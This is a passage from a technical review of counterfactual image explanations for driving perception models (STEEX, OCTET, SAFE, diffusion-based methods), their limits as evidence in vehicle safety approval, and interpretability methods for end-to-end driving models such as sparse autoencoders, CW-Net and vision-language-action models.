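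OCTET first has to find blobs that reproduce the photograph. An encoder makes a rough estimate, which the software then refines until the redrawn picture resembles the original, both to the eye and in the features the classifier computes from it. Only then does the search for a counterfactual begin. It uses the same kind of decision term as STEEX, but measures distance as

Σ (|φ_k − φ_k⁰| + |ψ_k − ψ_k⁰|)

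where φ_k holds the spatial values of blob k and ψ_k its appearance, and each pair of bars stands for the sum of the absolute differences. Adding up absolute changes favours altering a few things and leaving the rest alone, just as it favoured changing only the pedestrian in the worked example. The user can also restrict the search to positions, to appearance or to particular objects.

The classifier in these experiments has four yes-or-no outputs, for whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. "Move forward" and "stop" can both be true. The labels again came from BDD-OIA and the images from BDD100K. In one scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not output "stop". OCTET showed that it would have done so if that car had been closer and its brake lights more prominent, or if another car with lit brake lights had appeared elsewhere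 in the picture. The researchers had not expected the the second result. In another scene, the classifier allowed a left turn. Either moving a yellow car to the left or painting a double line on the road would have reversed this.

With a suitable choice of λ, OCTET changed about 99% or more of the decisions for every output. Settings that kept the image closer to the original lowered the success rate to about 80% for some outputs. STEEX had similar success rates in the same comparison, but its images were less realistic.

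Much of the remaining lack of realism comes from reconstructing the photograph, not from the counterfactual change. When Zemni and colleagues only reconstructed the images, the FID was already 53.3 for OCTET and 60.2 for STEEX. OCTET's reconstruction alone also changed the classifier's decision in about 9% of images, so a success rate that includes such images counts some changes caused by reconstruction as explanations. The share would have been 27% if the researchers had not also matched the classifier's features.

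Each counterfactual took about 28 seconds to generate, which is fast enough for development work or a crash investigation. Reconstruction took up 85% of that time. The next section covers a user study of whether such images help people understand a model.

OCTET also comes closest of the three methods to explaining perception. Zemni and colleagues applied it to a network that marks the drivable area in an image. They edited the network's output by hand, for instance by adding a neighbouring lane, and searched for a scene in which the network would produce the edited output. The resulting images suggest that the network treats a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line. They had to change only the decision term of the formula, to measure how well the network's output matched the edited one.

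### SAFE: a heat map steers the changes

*SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, 2023) objects that STEEX and OCTET let people choose which features may change, so the search can miss a smaller change elsewhere. SAFE instead uses Grad-CAM to decide where the image should change. It also trains a generator in advance to convert "stop" images into "go" images and vice versa, whereas STEEX and OCTET run a new search for each photograph.

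The generator receives the photograph, its Grad-CAM map and the desired output. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real photographs from generated ones and to predict the classifier's labels. Four terms make up the generator's loss. It has to fool the discriminator, produce an image that the discriminator assigns to the desired class, and be able to convert that image back into the original. The fourth term is new in SAFE:

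Σ |x_i − x′_i| (1 − s_i)

Here x_i and x′_i are the old and new values of pixel i, and s_i is its heat on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing a pixel by 50 brightness steps gives a penalty of 5 where the heat is 0.9 but 45 where it is 0.1, so the generator learns to make its changes mostly in the hot areas.

In the experiments, SAFE explains a go-or-stop classifier, a ResNet50 trained on BDD-OIA, using BDD100K images at 128 by 256 pixels. SAFE obtained the desired output for 93.8% of images, compared with 56.4% for StarGAN and 55.1% for AttentionGAN, two general image-conversion networks without heat maps. The heat maps helped to change decisions but did not make the images more realistic overall. SAFE's FID was 28.45, about the same as AttentionGAN's 28.90 and worse than StarGAN's 19.31.

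When Samadi and colleagues gave the new term five times as much weight, the success rate fell to 91.4% and the average pixel change rose from 0.021 to 0.026. The share of the image that changed stayed almost the same. They describe the result as fewer successful changes and a closer resemblance to the original, but the rise in pixel change contradicts the second claim. It is therefore doubtful that engineers can reliably use this weight to get smaller changes.

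SAFE's much lower (better) FID cannot be fairly compared with the 61.35 and 54.95 that Samadi and colleagues list for STEEX and OCTET, because SAFE's images have only a quarter as many pixels and its classifier is a different network. Samadi and colleagues say they took the other figures from the original papers, but Jacob and colleagues reported an FID of 58.8 for STEEX and a success rate above 99.5%, not the 97.3% given in the comparison.

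Samadi and colleagues claim that SAFE finds counterfactuals close to the decision boundary, but they did not measure how close they are. The loss is lower for a 99% probability of "go" than for 51%, so it favors changing the image more than is necessary to cross the boundary. In one example, the generator faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green light. The researchers infer that the classifier had learned to use relevant features, but because all three changes were made at once, an engineer can't tell whether the pedestrian mattered.

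SAFE also inherits the weaknesses of its heat maps. If Grad-CAM gives little heat to the pole under a stop sign, SAFE will avoid changing the pole, and its counterfactual will seem to confirm that only the sign matters. To check a heat map, an engineer needs a method that can change low-heat areas just as easily, such as STEEX restricted to the region being checked.

### Diffusion models since 2022

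Newer methods mostly replace these generators with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The software adds enough noise to a photograph to obscure its details but preserve its overall structure. It then removes the noise in small steps, and at each step the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards the desired output. The diffusion model keeps the picture realistic by removing whatever does not look like part of a photograph.

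Classifiers are trained on clean images, and their gradients are unreliable on noisy ones. DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie published in 2022, solves this by producing a complete clean image at every step and calculating the gradient from that. If the process starts 60 steps from the clean image, this takes about 1,800 rounds of noise removal instead of 60. Farid and colleagues instead work with compressed images. For each patch, they compare the direction of the classifier's gradient with the direction a diffusion model would take towards the desired class. If the angle between them is too large, the software ignores the gradient there, since it is probably adversarial. Their tests covered animals, flowers, faces and everyday objects, but no driving classifier.

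*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) made DiME more than 30 times faster in a test on portraits by estimating the clean image in one step. It also limits where the image can change. For road scenes, it selects the 10% of pixels with the strongest gradients, plus a small margin, and restores the rest from the original. It repeats the selection at every step, so the editable area can shift as the image changes, which SAFE's single heat map does not allow.

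Guo and colleagues compared several methods on a BDD100K classifier that chooses between moving forward and slowing down. Besides DiME, they tested ACE, which uses a diffusion model to filter noise out of adversarial changes, and TiME, which uses a text-to-image model.

| Method | FID | FID against other photographs | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 58.80 | Not reported | 99.5% |
| DiME | 7.94 | 11.40 | 90.5% |
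| ACE | 1.02 | 6.25 | 99.9% |
| TiME | 51.50 | 76.18 | 81.8% |
| MaskDiME | 3.19 | 7.85 | 100% |

The improvement over STEEX is large, but FID exaggerates it. It compares the changed images with their own originals, so a method that returned every photograph unchanged would score a perfect 0. This favours ACE and MaskDiME, which leave most pixels almost as they were, over STEEX, which redraws the entire scene. The third column reduces this advantage by comparing the changed images with different, unchanged photographs. ACE's score is then six times as high, though still good. TiME's results show that using a diffusion model does not guarantee realistic road scenes.

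Neither measure shows whether an explanation is correct. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that there are no known right answers to check counterfactual images against. A method could score well in every column by finding one small, realistic change, even if it missed a more important one.

The newest methods are designed to combine realistic images with finer control over what changes. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (ICML 2026) divides an image into objects, as OCTET does, but draws them with a diffusion model. It adjusts the objects' codes and the image together, so it can target one object or part of one. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) organises the changes by concept, while *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) aims to produce counterfactuals at scale for large general-purpose vision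 models. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds causal guidance to the search.

### Which models these methods explain

The word "counterfactual" also has another meaning in driving research. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) is about models that predict what the cameras would have recorded if the car had taken a different action. Such a prediction can show what might have happened if the car had braked, but it does not explain why the car didn't brake. Among the methods that do explain a model's output, the driving experiments cover the following:

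| Method | Model explained | What can change in the image |
|---|---|---|
| STEEX | Go-or-stop classifier | Appearance of each class of object or surface |
| OCTET | Classifier for forward, stop, left and right; network that marks the drivable area | Appearance, position, size and presence of objects |
| SAFE | Go-or-stop classifier | Pixels, mainly where the heat map is hot |
| DiME, ACE, TiME and MaskDiME | Go-or-stop classifier | Pixels, within selected areas in ACE and MaskDiME |

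None of these models is an object detector, and modular software like Autoware's has no go-or-stop classifier. If STEEX shows that a classifier reacts to green gleams on buildings, that is not evidence that BEVDet does, even if both networks receive the same photograph. *What Do They See?* (2026) comes closer to testing the software that drives a car. It removes objects from images and measures how a model's planned path changes. The section on end-to-end models discusses this approach.

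In principle, the formula also works for a detector. OCTET's experiment with the drivable area shows that researchers can replace the decision term and keep the rest. For the pedestrian at dusk, who scored 0.17, the new term could require a pedestrian box in the right place with a score of at least 0.2. The software could then move the van, brighten the scene or change the pedestrian's clothes, and find which of these needs the smallest change.

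The narrow gap between 0.17 and 0.2 would make this difficult. Redrawing a scene with OCTET already changes some go-or-stop decisions, so it could easily shift a detector's score by 0.03. An engineer would first have to confirm that the redrawn but otherwise unchanged scene still scores about 0.17. Small or inconspicuous objects may also disappear when the scene is redrawn. Zemni and colleagues found that some grey cars disappeared into the road when they left out one of the terms controlling the reconstruction, and a half-hidden pedestrian at dusk is even harder to reconstruct.

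BEVDet raises a further problem because it combines many images. Software that moved the van in one image would have to move it consistently in every other image that shows it, including those from earlier frames, but the methods in the table edit one image at a time. Autoware's single-image detector, YOLOX, would be a more realistic place to start.

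## What counterfactual images can prove about safety

Counterfactual images can suggest conditions that a manufacturer should test, and a single image can sometimes refute a claim in a safety case. They seem well suited to regulators because they deal with causes and anyone can look at them, but they can't show how often a car fails, which an approval authority needs to know.

### The argument for using them in approval

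The strongest argument for counterfactual images is that they show what an assessor needs to know when a detector misses a pedestrian, which is what would have changed the output. The image might show the same street with a van parked a little further back. The manufacturer can share it without revealing the network's weights or training data. A collection of such images can also expose triggering conditions, such as low sun, and unsuspected biases, such as the green gleam on a facade that made STEEX's classifier output "move forward".

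Nobody seems to have made this whole argument for vehicle approval, but researchers have made most of its parts. Samadi and colleagues, who developed SAFE, call interpretability "essential for reliability, regulatory compliance, and end-user trust" in automated driving. Omeiza and colleagues expect explanations in general to give auditors "an easier auditing process". *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) says counterfactuals offer "a chance to learn from mistakes", and *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) suggests using them to stress-test perception models in rare situations. The point about trade secrets comes from Wachter and colleagues, who were writing about decisions such as loans.

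### What an assessor would actually receive

A counterfactual for one image can help a crash investigator by showing what would have changed the detector's output. An approval assessor also needs to know how often the detector fails, but the counterfactual can only help explain the causes of failure.

A counterfactual image from STEEX shows what the classifier outputs for that image, but not what would have happened on the road. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which concern a classifier's output, from counterfactual image generation, which concerns how a picture would have looked if something in the world had been different. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* blurs a similar distinction when it suggests that counterfactual explanations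 can also assess the consequences of a vehicle's actions.

The search can also end in adversarial noise, from which an assessor learns very little. Training a network to resist such noise makes its counterfactuals more meaningful, but *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* notes that networks trained this way are often much less accurate. An authority that required meaningful counterfactuals might therefore get a detector that misses more people.

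Making a counterfactual image usually requires access to the network, though viewing one does not. Samadi and colleagues call the model they explain a "grey-box" because SAFE uses its gradients. OCTET requires similar access to the classifier it explains. To protect its trade secrets, the manufacturer would have to make the images itself or let the authority's staff make them on its premises. If it makes them itself, it can choose which ones to show, unless the authority picks the photographs and the settings.

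### Do people find the fault?

Zemni and colleagues tested whether OCTET's images help people discover a hidden bias. They trained a classifier to predict whether a car can turn right, and deliberately biased it so that cars on the left side of the road also affected its output. Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 photographs with the classifier's decisions. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, also saw a counterfactual for each photograph. All the volunteers then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new photographs, without counterfactuals, and described any odd behaviour they had noticed.

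| | With counterfactuals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 |
| Correct predictions | 70% | 52.5% |
| Participants who mentioned the left side | 65% | 0% |

The first group predicted about two more of the 12 decisions correctly, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0028). One participant asked whether the developers had mirrored their training images without changing the labels, a plausible cause of such a flaw that an engineer could check quickly.

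The result is encouraging, especially since heat maps did not help people find planted signals in Adebayo and colleagues' study. But the conditions were favourable. Zemni and colleagues report that half of the classifier's decisions in each set of photographs were wrong, which makes a flaw easier to notice than in a good model. They also counted anyone who used the word "left" as having found the bias. Even so, seven of the 20 people who saw the counterfactuals did not mention the bias.

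A stronger comparison might also have reduced the advantage. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) reports a study with 240 people and a classifier for two invented animals built from blocks. The animals differed in the position of their legs, but the classifier also relied on colour and, to a lesser extent, on the shape of the blocks. Some participants saw counterfactuals, and others saw 50 ordinary images sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured one animal. Both groups did about equally well at identifying the relevant features, although counterfactuals helped with some of them. Poor image generation is unlikely to explain this result, because the classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its own features back into an image.

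An assessor might therefore learn as much from a well-sorted page of a detector's successes and failures as from counterfactual images, and the page is much easier to produce. Sixt and colleagues also noticed in pilot studies that people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so finding a fault does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

*ACTER* (2024) reports a later study on a highway driving task. Participants saw car crashes with counterfactual explanations that changed the car's earlier actions rather than an image. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. In *GLOBE-CE* (2023), 24 people with a background in AI used summaries of many counterfactuals, again without images, to look for bias. With one method, seven of eight participants said they saw a bias in what it would take to change a decision, but none described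 it correctly. To do so, they would have needed to know how many cases each rule applied to, and an assessor with a folder of counterfactual road scenes would lack the same information.

There is little other evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* counts more than 100 counterfactual methods, of which researchers had tested only about 7% on users. Some newer tests measure which images people prefer. Participants in the user study for *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* preferred its edits, but people can like an image without learning anything about the model from it.

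### Rain on a dry street

Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian on a dry evening, and an engineer wants to know whether it would have done so in rain. Besides changing the sky, rain makes the road reflect headlights and traffic lights, and people put up umbrellas. If a generator darkens the sky but leaves the road dry, the image is not what the camera would have recorded in rain.

A better generator does not fully solve this, because it can match all the available data and still give the wrong answer. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels almost never determine how a picture would have looked if one feature had been different. They also prove that determining this remains impossible in general even when the causal structure (which features influence which others) is known.

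Their example is about ageing and grey hair, but the same numbers can be used for rain. Suppose the road has bright reflections in 40% of rainy photographs and 20% of dry ones. The engineer starts with a dry photograph without reflections and asks how likely reflections would have been on that street in rain. Of 100 streets, 20 would have reflections when dry and 40 would have them in rain, but the photographs do not show how many streets belong to both groups.

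| Streets with reflections in rain | Streets that gain reflections, out of the 80 without them when dry | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 that have them when dry, plus 20 others | 20 | 25% |
| 40% of each group | 32 | 40% |
| Only streets that lack them when dry | 40 | 50% |

All three rows fit the same photographs, because no camera can record a street both wet and dry at the same moment. They also fit the knowledge that rain causes reflections. Without that knowledge, even 0% would fit, since the rainy photographs might come from a town with smoother roads that reflect in any weather. Unlabelled features, perhaps including umbrellas, add further uncertainty.

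This result limits what a generated image can prove about the world, but not about the network. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the image, that shows how it responds to that image, however unrealistic the rain is. The engineer still can't conclude that the car would have failed to detect her on that street if it had rained.

In Pan and Bareinboim's compromise, the user chooses the features that matter, and the generator only has to keep their probabilities within the range that the data and the causal structure allow, here 25% to 50%. For a safety test, it may be simpler to draw the rainy street both with and without reflections. If the detector finds the pedestrian in both versions, the engineer doesn't need to know which one is right. An approval assessor can avoid the problem by asking for tests on real rainy streets, since approval doesn't depend on how one dry street would have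 looked in the rain.

Crash investigators need to know what would have happened in a single event, and *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* shows that a convincing video can get this wrong. The researchers simulated 186 cases, such as a car emerging from a side street, and replayed each with the automated vehicle accelerating, slowing down or stopping instead. They had two video-generating models predict the replay from the start of the original recording and the vehicle's new path. On a scale where 0 matches a replay without the event and 1 matches the true replay, the models scored 0.38 and 0.31. They often left out the car that had emerged. When the researchers also used the rest of the original recording, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

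An investigator who relied on the first kind of video might conclude that a different manoeuvre would have prevented a crash, when the crash was missing only because the model had removed the other car. The better method uses what really happened, but it was tested on only about a second of driving, and the other vehicles did not react during that time.

### Several answers, missing pictures and rigged models

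One decision usually has several valid counterfactuals, such as the yellow car and the double line that OCTET found for the same left turn. A manufacturer could choose the most harmless-looking image for its safety case.

The usual reply is to provide several counterfactuals, but then someone has to decide which ones matter. Closeness to the original is a poor guide. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), 20 crowd workers chose between counterfactuals, and their choice matched the closest one in only 63.81% of cases. However, they were judging advice on how to change a decision. For road safety, it would make more sense to rank changes by how often they occur in traffic. A setting sun would then rank above a slightly purple stop sign, because it happens every day, even though it alters nearly every pixel.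 An authority could require a separate search for each condition on an agreed list, and ask to see all the results.

A generator also can't draw everything that might cause a failure. Zemni and colleagues report that STEEX sometimes loses lane markings and brake lights even when it only reconstructs a photograph. Rare objects are a harder problem because OCTET's generator and its classifier learned from closely related images. If those images contain hardly any stop signs tied to fences, the classifier may fail to recognise one and the generator will probably never draw one. Engineers can train the generator on more varied images or insert photographs of unusual objects, but they won't know what is still missing. A search that finds no dangerous counterfactual is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

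Finally, a developer can build a model that produces misleading counterfactuals. Dylan Slack and colleagues did this in 2021 with tabular data on loans and violent crime rather than images. Their models looked fair to an auditor who compared the counterfactuals for two groups of people, but after a slight change to the input, the same search found much easier ways for one group to change the decision. This works because many searches follow the slope of the model's output from a starting point, so they can miss a nearby counterfactual and end at a distant one.

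A manufacturer might be able to train a detector so that counterfactual searches rarely produce images with glare. Even without intent to deceive, a search is unreliable if it gives different results for two nearly identical photographs. An assessor can check the result by repeating the search from slightly altered photographs and with a second method. The best protection is to test directly how many stop signs the car misses on a real road, because rigging the search does not change that number.

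### From one missed stop sign to a failure rate

Safety engineers already have to look for conditions that cause failures. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the earlier version of ISO 21448 required them to identify events "that can trigger potentially hazardous behavior", which can become test scenarios. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) points out that there are far too many possible conditions to list by hand. Engineers can use counterfactual images to help choose which conditions to test.

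At present, experts often have to identify the conditions that cause perception to perform poorly. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee and Gansch (2023) use a statistical test to select relevant scenes, ask experts what might have caused trouble in them, add the suggestions to a probabilistic model and test again. Counterfactual images could help the experts make these suggestions. In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) turn counterfactuals into general explanations in words. They then edit images to measure whether the named feature changes the model's output. The method revealed unexpected biases on several datasets, including driving scenes.

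In an invented case, a test car drives past a stop sign on a sunny evening. The detector gives the sign a score of 0.12, below its cut-off of 0.35. The engineers first redraw the scene without changing anything and get 0.13, so redrawing alone has little effect on the score. They then search for a small change that raises the score above the cut-off. Removing the glare around the sign raises it to 0.60, while changing the pole or the hedge barely affects it.

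The engineers now hypothesize that the detector misses more stop signs when the sun is low and close to the sign in the camera's view. To confirm a triggering condition, *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* compares tests with and without the condition and looks for the threshold at which it starts to matter. The engineers could do this in a simulator by moving the sun one degree at a time. Suppose the misses begin when the sun is within 12 degrees of the sign.

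Real glare may behave differently from the glare in counterfactual images, so the engineers also need a test set from real roads. They choose 300 junctions and drive up to each one twice, once with the sun within 12 degrees of the sign and once with the sun elsewhere, so that the sign, the pole and the road stay the same. They count approaches rather than frames, because glare can spoil every frame of an approach.

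| Position of the sun | Approaches | Missed signs | Miss rate | Plausible range (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the sign | 300 | 12 | 4% | About 2% to 7% |
| Elsewhere | 300 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 1% |

If both rows had shown similar rates, the engineers would have dropped the hypothesis or looked for a combination of causes, such as glare on a faded sign. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) uses Bayesian networks to model how such conditions affect the rate of missed detections.

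The 4% applies only to low sun, so the engineers also need to know how often the car will encounter it. If the car comes to 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and 1% of them have the sun close behind, it approaches two signs in low sun and misses an average of 0.08. That is one missed sign every 12,500 miles, or one every 7,000 to 25,000 miles or so given the range in the table.

If the vehicle's hazard analysis allows only one missed sign in 100,000 miles, the detector fails. The car would make 200 approaches in low sun over that distance, so it could miss at most one in 200, even if it never missed a sign in any other conditions. After retraining the detector, the engineers would need about 600 new approaches in low sun without a miss to be 95% confident that it meets this limit. The engineers used the counterfactual to decide which condition to test, but they did not get any of these rates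 from it.

More counterfactuals would not have produced a rate either. STEEX and OCTET can change more than 99% of a classifier's decisions, but a high success rate does not mean the classifier is bad, because even a perfect stop-sign detector has a counterfactual for every sign it finds, namely the same junction without the sign.

A single image can still disprove a general claim. If a safety case states that the colour of buildings never affects the decision to keep driving, one realistic image in which it does is enough to refute that claim. The manufacturer might object that no camera would ever record such a scene, and the assessor could respond by staging it on a test track.

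A crash investigator can also use a counterfactual as evidence, because the question concerns only one event. Suppose the network missed a stop sign in glare. If it reliably detects the sign when the glare is removed from the recorded images by more than one editing method, and still misses it when the images are reconstructed with the glare left in, the investigator has good reason to say that glare contributed to the miss. Deciding whether the rest of the fleet needs a recall would still require measuring how often glare contributes to such misses.

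## Explaining end-to-end driving models

If the car that missed the pedestrian at dusk had run an end-to-end model, engineers might have no score or object list to examine, and there would be no separate detector to test. Researchers are trying to recover some of this information by finding meaningful features inside the network, rerunning it on edited images, building named concepts into it or training it to write out its reasons. The written reasons are the easiest to understand, but in several recent models they do not reliably determine or even describe the planned path.

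### Models on the road or close to it

The British company Wayve already runs end-to-end models on public streets, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026). NVIDIA supplies such models to other companies. On 4 August 2026 it released Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use in robotaxis and other automated vehicles. The model outputs a path together with a written chain of reasoning, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体) in *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. NVIDIA followed in November with Alpamayo 2 Edge, which the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 also describes as end-to-end in *英伟达博客发声*.

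### Splitting the network's activity into features

Gagvani and colleagues built a small end-to-end driving model to study. It receives one image from a front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion and the intended route (straight, left or right). It condenses these inputs into 384 numbers, uses those numbers to generate 50 possible paths for the next five seconds, and picks the path with the lowest predicted error. On recorded drives, its paths were on average 1.40 metres from the real ones, slightly closer than those of three comparable models.

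The 384 numbers are hard to read because each one usually contributes to several unrelated things. Suppose a smaller network stored two facts in two numbers. A red light adds (3, 1) for each unit of strength, and a left turn adds (1, 3). With a red light of strength 2 and a left turn of strength 1, the network holds (7, 5), and each number depends on both facts. Someone who knew the two patterns could recover the strengths 2 and 1.

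A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such patterns from examples. It computes

z = max(0, top₂₄(Wx)) and x̂ = Dz

where x holds the driving model's 384 numbers after rescaling, and z holds the strengths of 384 features. The operation top₂₄ keeps the 24 largest values and sets the rest to zero. W and D are weights, which training adjusts until the reconstruction x̂ is as close as possible to x. Because only 24 features may be active at once, the autoencoder does best when each feature captures something that recurs in many scenes. The researchers gave it no labels, so they had to work out afterwards what the features meant.

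They looked for features that tended to be active in the same scenes and found four groups. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the 50 scenes that most activated each group are from the average.

| Features in the group | Route | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Straight | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| 36 | Left | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| 34 | Straight | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| 27 | Right | −1.04 | +1.12 |

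The most active group identifies the route correctly in 98.3% of scenes. This is a good check on the method, because the researchers knew that the network had this information. But it reveals little about perception, because the network receives the route and the past speed directly as inputs. None of the four groups represents pedestrians, signs or traffic lights.

To measure the camera's influence, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the network, each with three routes and two past motions (standing still and driving steadily at about 21 km/h). The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the route and past motion.

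### Rerunning the planner on edited images

The researchers then tested whether individual features respond to things in the scene. They used an object detector to list what was in each of 1,000 scenes. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, proposed at most one edit per scene from a fixed list, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and a diffusion model rendered it. The researchers reran the planner with the same route and past motion, so any change in its features or path had to come from the image.

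Of the 615 edited images, 193 changed a green light to red, 95 changed a red light to green, 145 added a pedestrian and 46 added a stop sign. The other 136 contained different edits, such as a removed traffic light. In one example, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In one failed edit, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. In another image, the new stop sign was clear, but the path became only slightly shorter. That could be a weakness in the driving model itself, and an assessor would want to know how often it occurs.

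A feature can respond to a pedestrian without affecting what the car does. Gagvani and colleagues therefore increased individual features by hand and let the planner continue from the altered values. Increasing the best feature for braking made the planned braking harder in every scene they tested. They then compared each feature's effect on braking with its response to edited scenes. If adding a pedestrian activates a feature, increasing that feature should make the car brake harder. Across the edits that should make a car stop, the direction of a feature's response correctly predicted the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

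A stronger link would help engineers determine whether perception or planning failed in a crash, a distinction that is lost when one network does both. They could find the features that normally respond to pedestrians and check whether those features were active in the recorded frames. Active features would mean that the network had detected the pedestrian but planned badly, and inactive ones would mean that perception had failed. A match of 61% is too weak for this, and the list of edits did not include a pedestrian partly hidden by a van.

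Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are moderate and that some features respond to the image without clearly affecting braking. They also note that they studied a single-camera planner and that flawed edits may distort the results. All their tests were open-loop, meaning the model planned a path but no car followed it. In a moving car, braking slightly too late would bring the pedestrian closer in the next image, and these tests cannot show how the model would then react.

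A small additional network that used the features to correct the scores of the 50 paths reduced the planner's error by 3.44%. The same correction using the original 384 numbers achieved 80% of that gain, so most of the gain did not depend on the autoencoder.

The edited images are also useful without the autoencoder. To check whether an added pedestrian makes the car brake, an assessor can compare the model's paths before and after the edit. The assessor should also make irrelevant edits, such as repainting a shopfront, to see how much the path changes when nothing important has changed.

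### Motional and MIT: concepts that determine the path

The robotaxi company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a system that displays the reasons for a vehicle's actions while it drives. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) first described it in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026.

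CW-Net adds a classifier to the middle of an existing planner. The classifier converts the planner's internal numbers into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and the last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a path. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author of the study, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planners.

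Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the last part of the planner acts only on the concepts. In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". There was no such vehicle, but the explanation correctly identified the concept the planner was acting on, which an engineer needs to know to repair the planner.

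In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decision on the cyclist. A separate emergency system had braked the car. After seeing this, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist. MIT News writes that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", whereas Tomov writes that the vehicle detected the cyclist properly but the experimental planner failed to respond to the cyclist. Tomov's version fits the design better, because the planner in the preprint receives a list of objects detected by other software.

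For the same reason, CW-Net does not explain a fully end-to-end model. It can show that a planner ignored a cyclist on the list, but not why the perception network left a pedestrian off it.

The researchers also tested the explanations on 120 people who were not experts, using real situations from Las Vegas. The explanations significantly improved the participants' predictions of what the vehicle would do. This result is more relevant to safety than whether people liked the explanations, because a safety driver has to anticipate the vehicle's mistakes.

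The guarantee of faithfulness covers only the step from the concepts to the path, not the step from the scene to the concepts. The preprint reports weak accuracy in recognising the concepts, so "close to cyclist" may influence the path even when something other than a nearby cyclist activated it. And in one of the three track cases, which involved parked cars, the researchers used a variant whose concepts do not determine the decision. An assessor would therefore need to know which variant is in the car and how often it recognises each concept correctly.

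### Models that write out their reasons

CW-Net can display only the concepts its developers have chosen, whereas a vision-language-action model, which produces both text and a driving path, can describe almost anything. The Alpamayo models write one sentence, for example that the car will nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of its lane. A diffusion model then uses the language model's internal state to produce the path.

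Such models have to learn their reasons from examples, but recordings of human driving rarely include the driver's reasons. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes one solution. Software works out from the recorded path what the car did, such as slowing to a stop. Vision-language models then suggest reasons in the scene that would fit this action, and the system selects the most consistent one. If a driver braked because of a child on the pavement, the system might record the reason as "red light ahead". A model trained on this text learns to give reasons that fit the manoeuvre, which may not be the driver's actual reasons.

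Generating text also delays the plan. The planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) takes 43 milliseconds to produce a plan without text and 102 milliseconds with ten tokens (words or parts of words). A car at 50 km/h travels 0.8 metres in the extra 59 milliseconds. That delay is acceptable for a short phrase, but it would be much longer if the car had to finish writing a long explanation before planning. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) treats the limited speed of on-board computers as a central problem for these models.

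### Does the stated reason govern the path?

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. In one experiment, they deleted the text that a model had written about a scene. In another, they changed the decision in that text, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left". Each time, the model produced a new path from the same images. Rewording alone can shift the path, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also blanked the camera images. The distances below are averages over the whole path.

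| Model | Shift when the text was deleted | Shift when the decision was rewritten | Shift when the cameras were blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 scenes |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few scenes |
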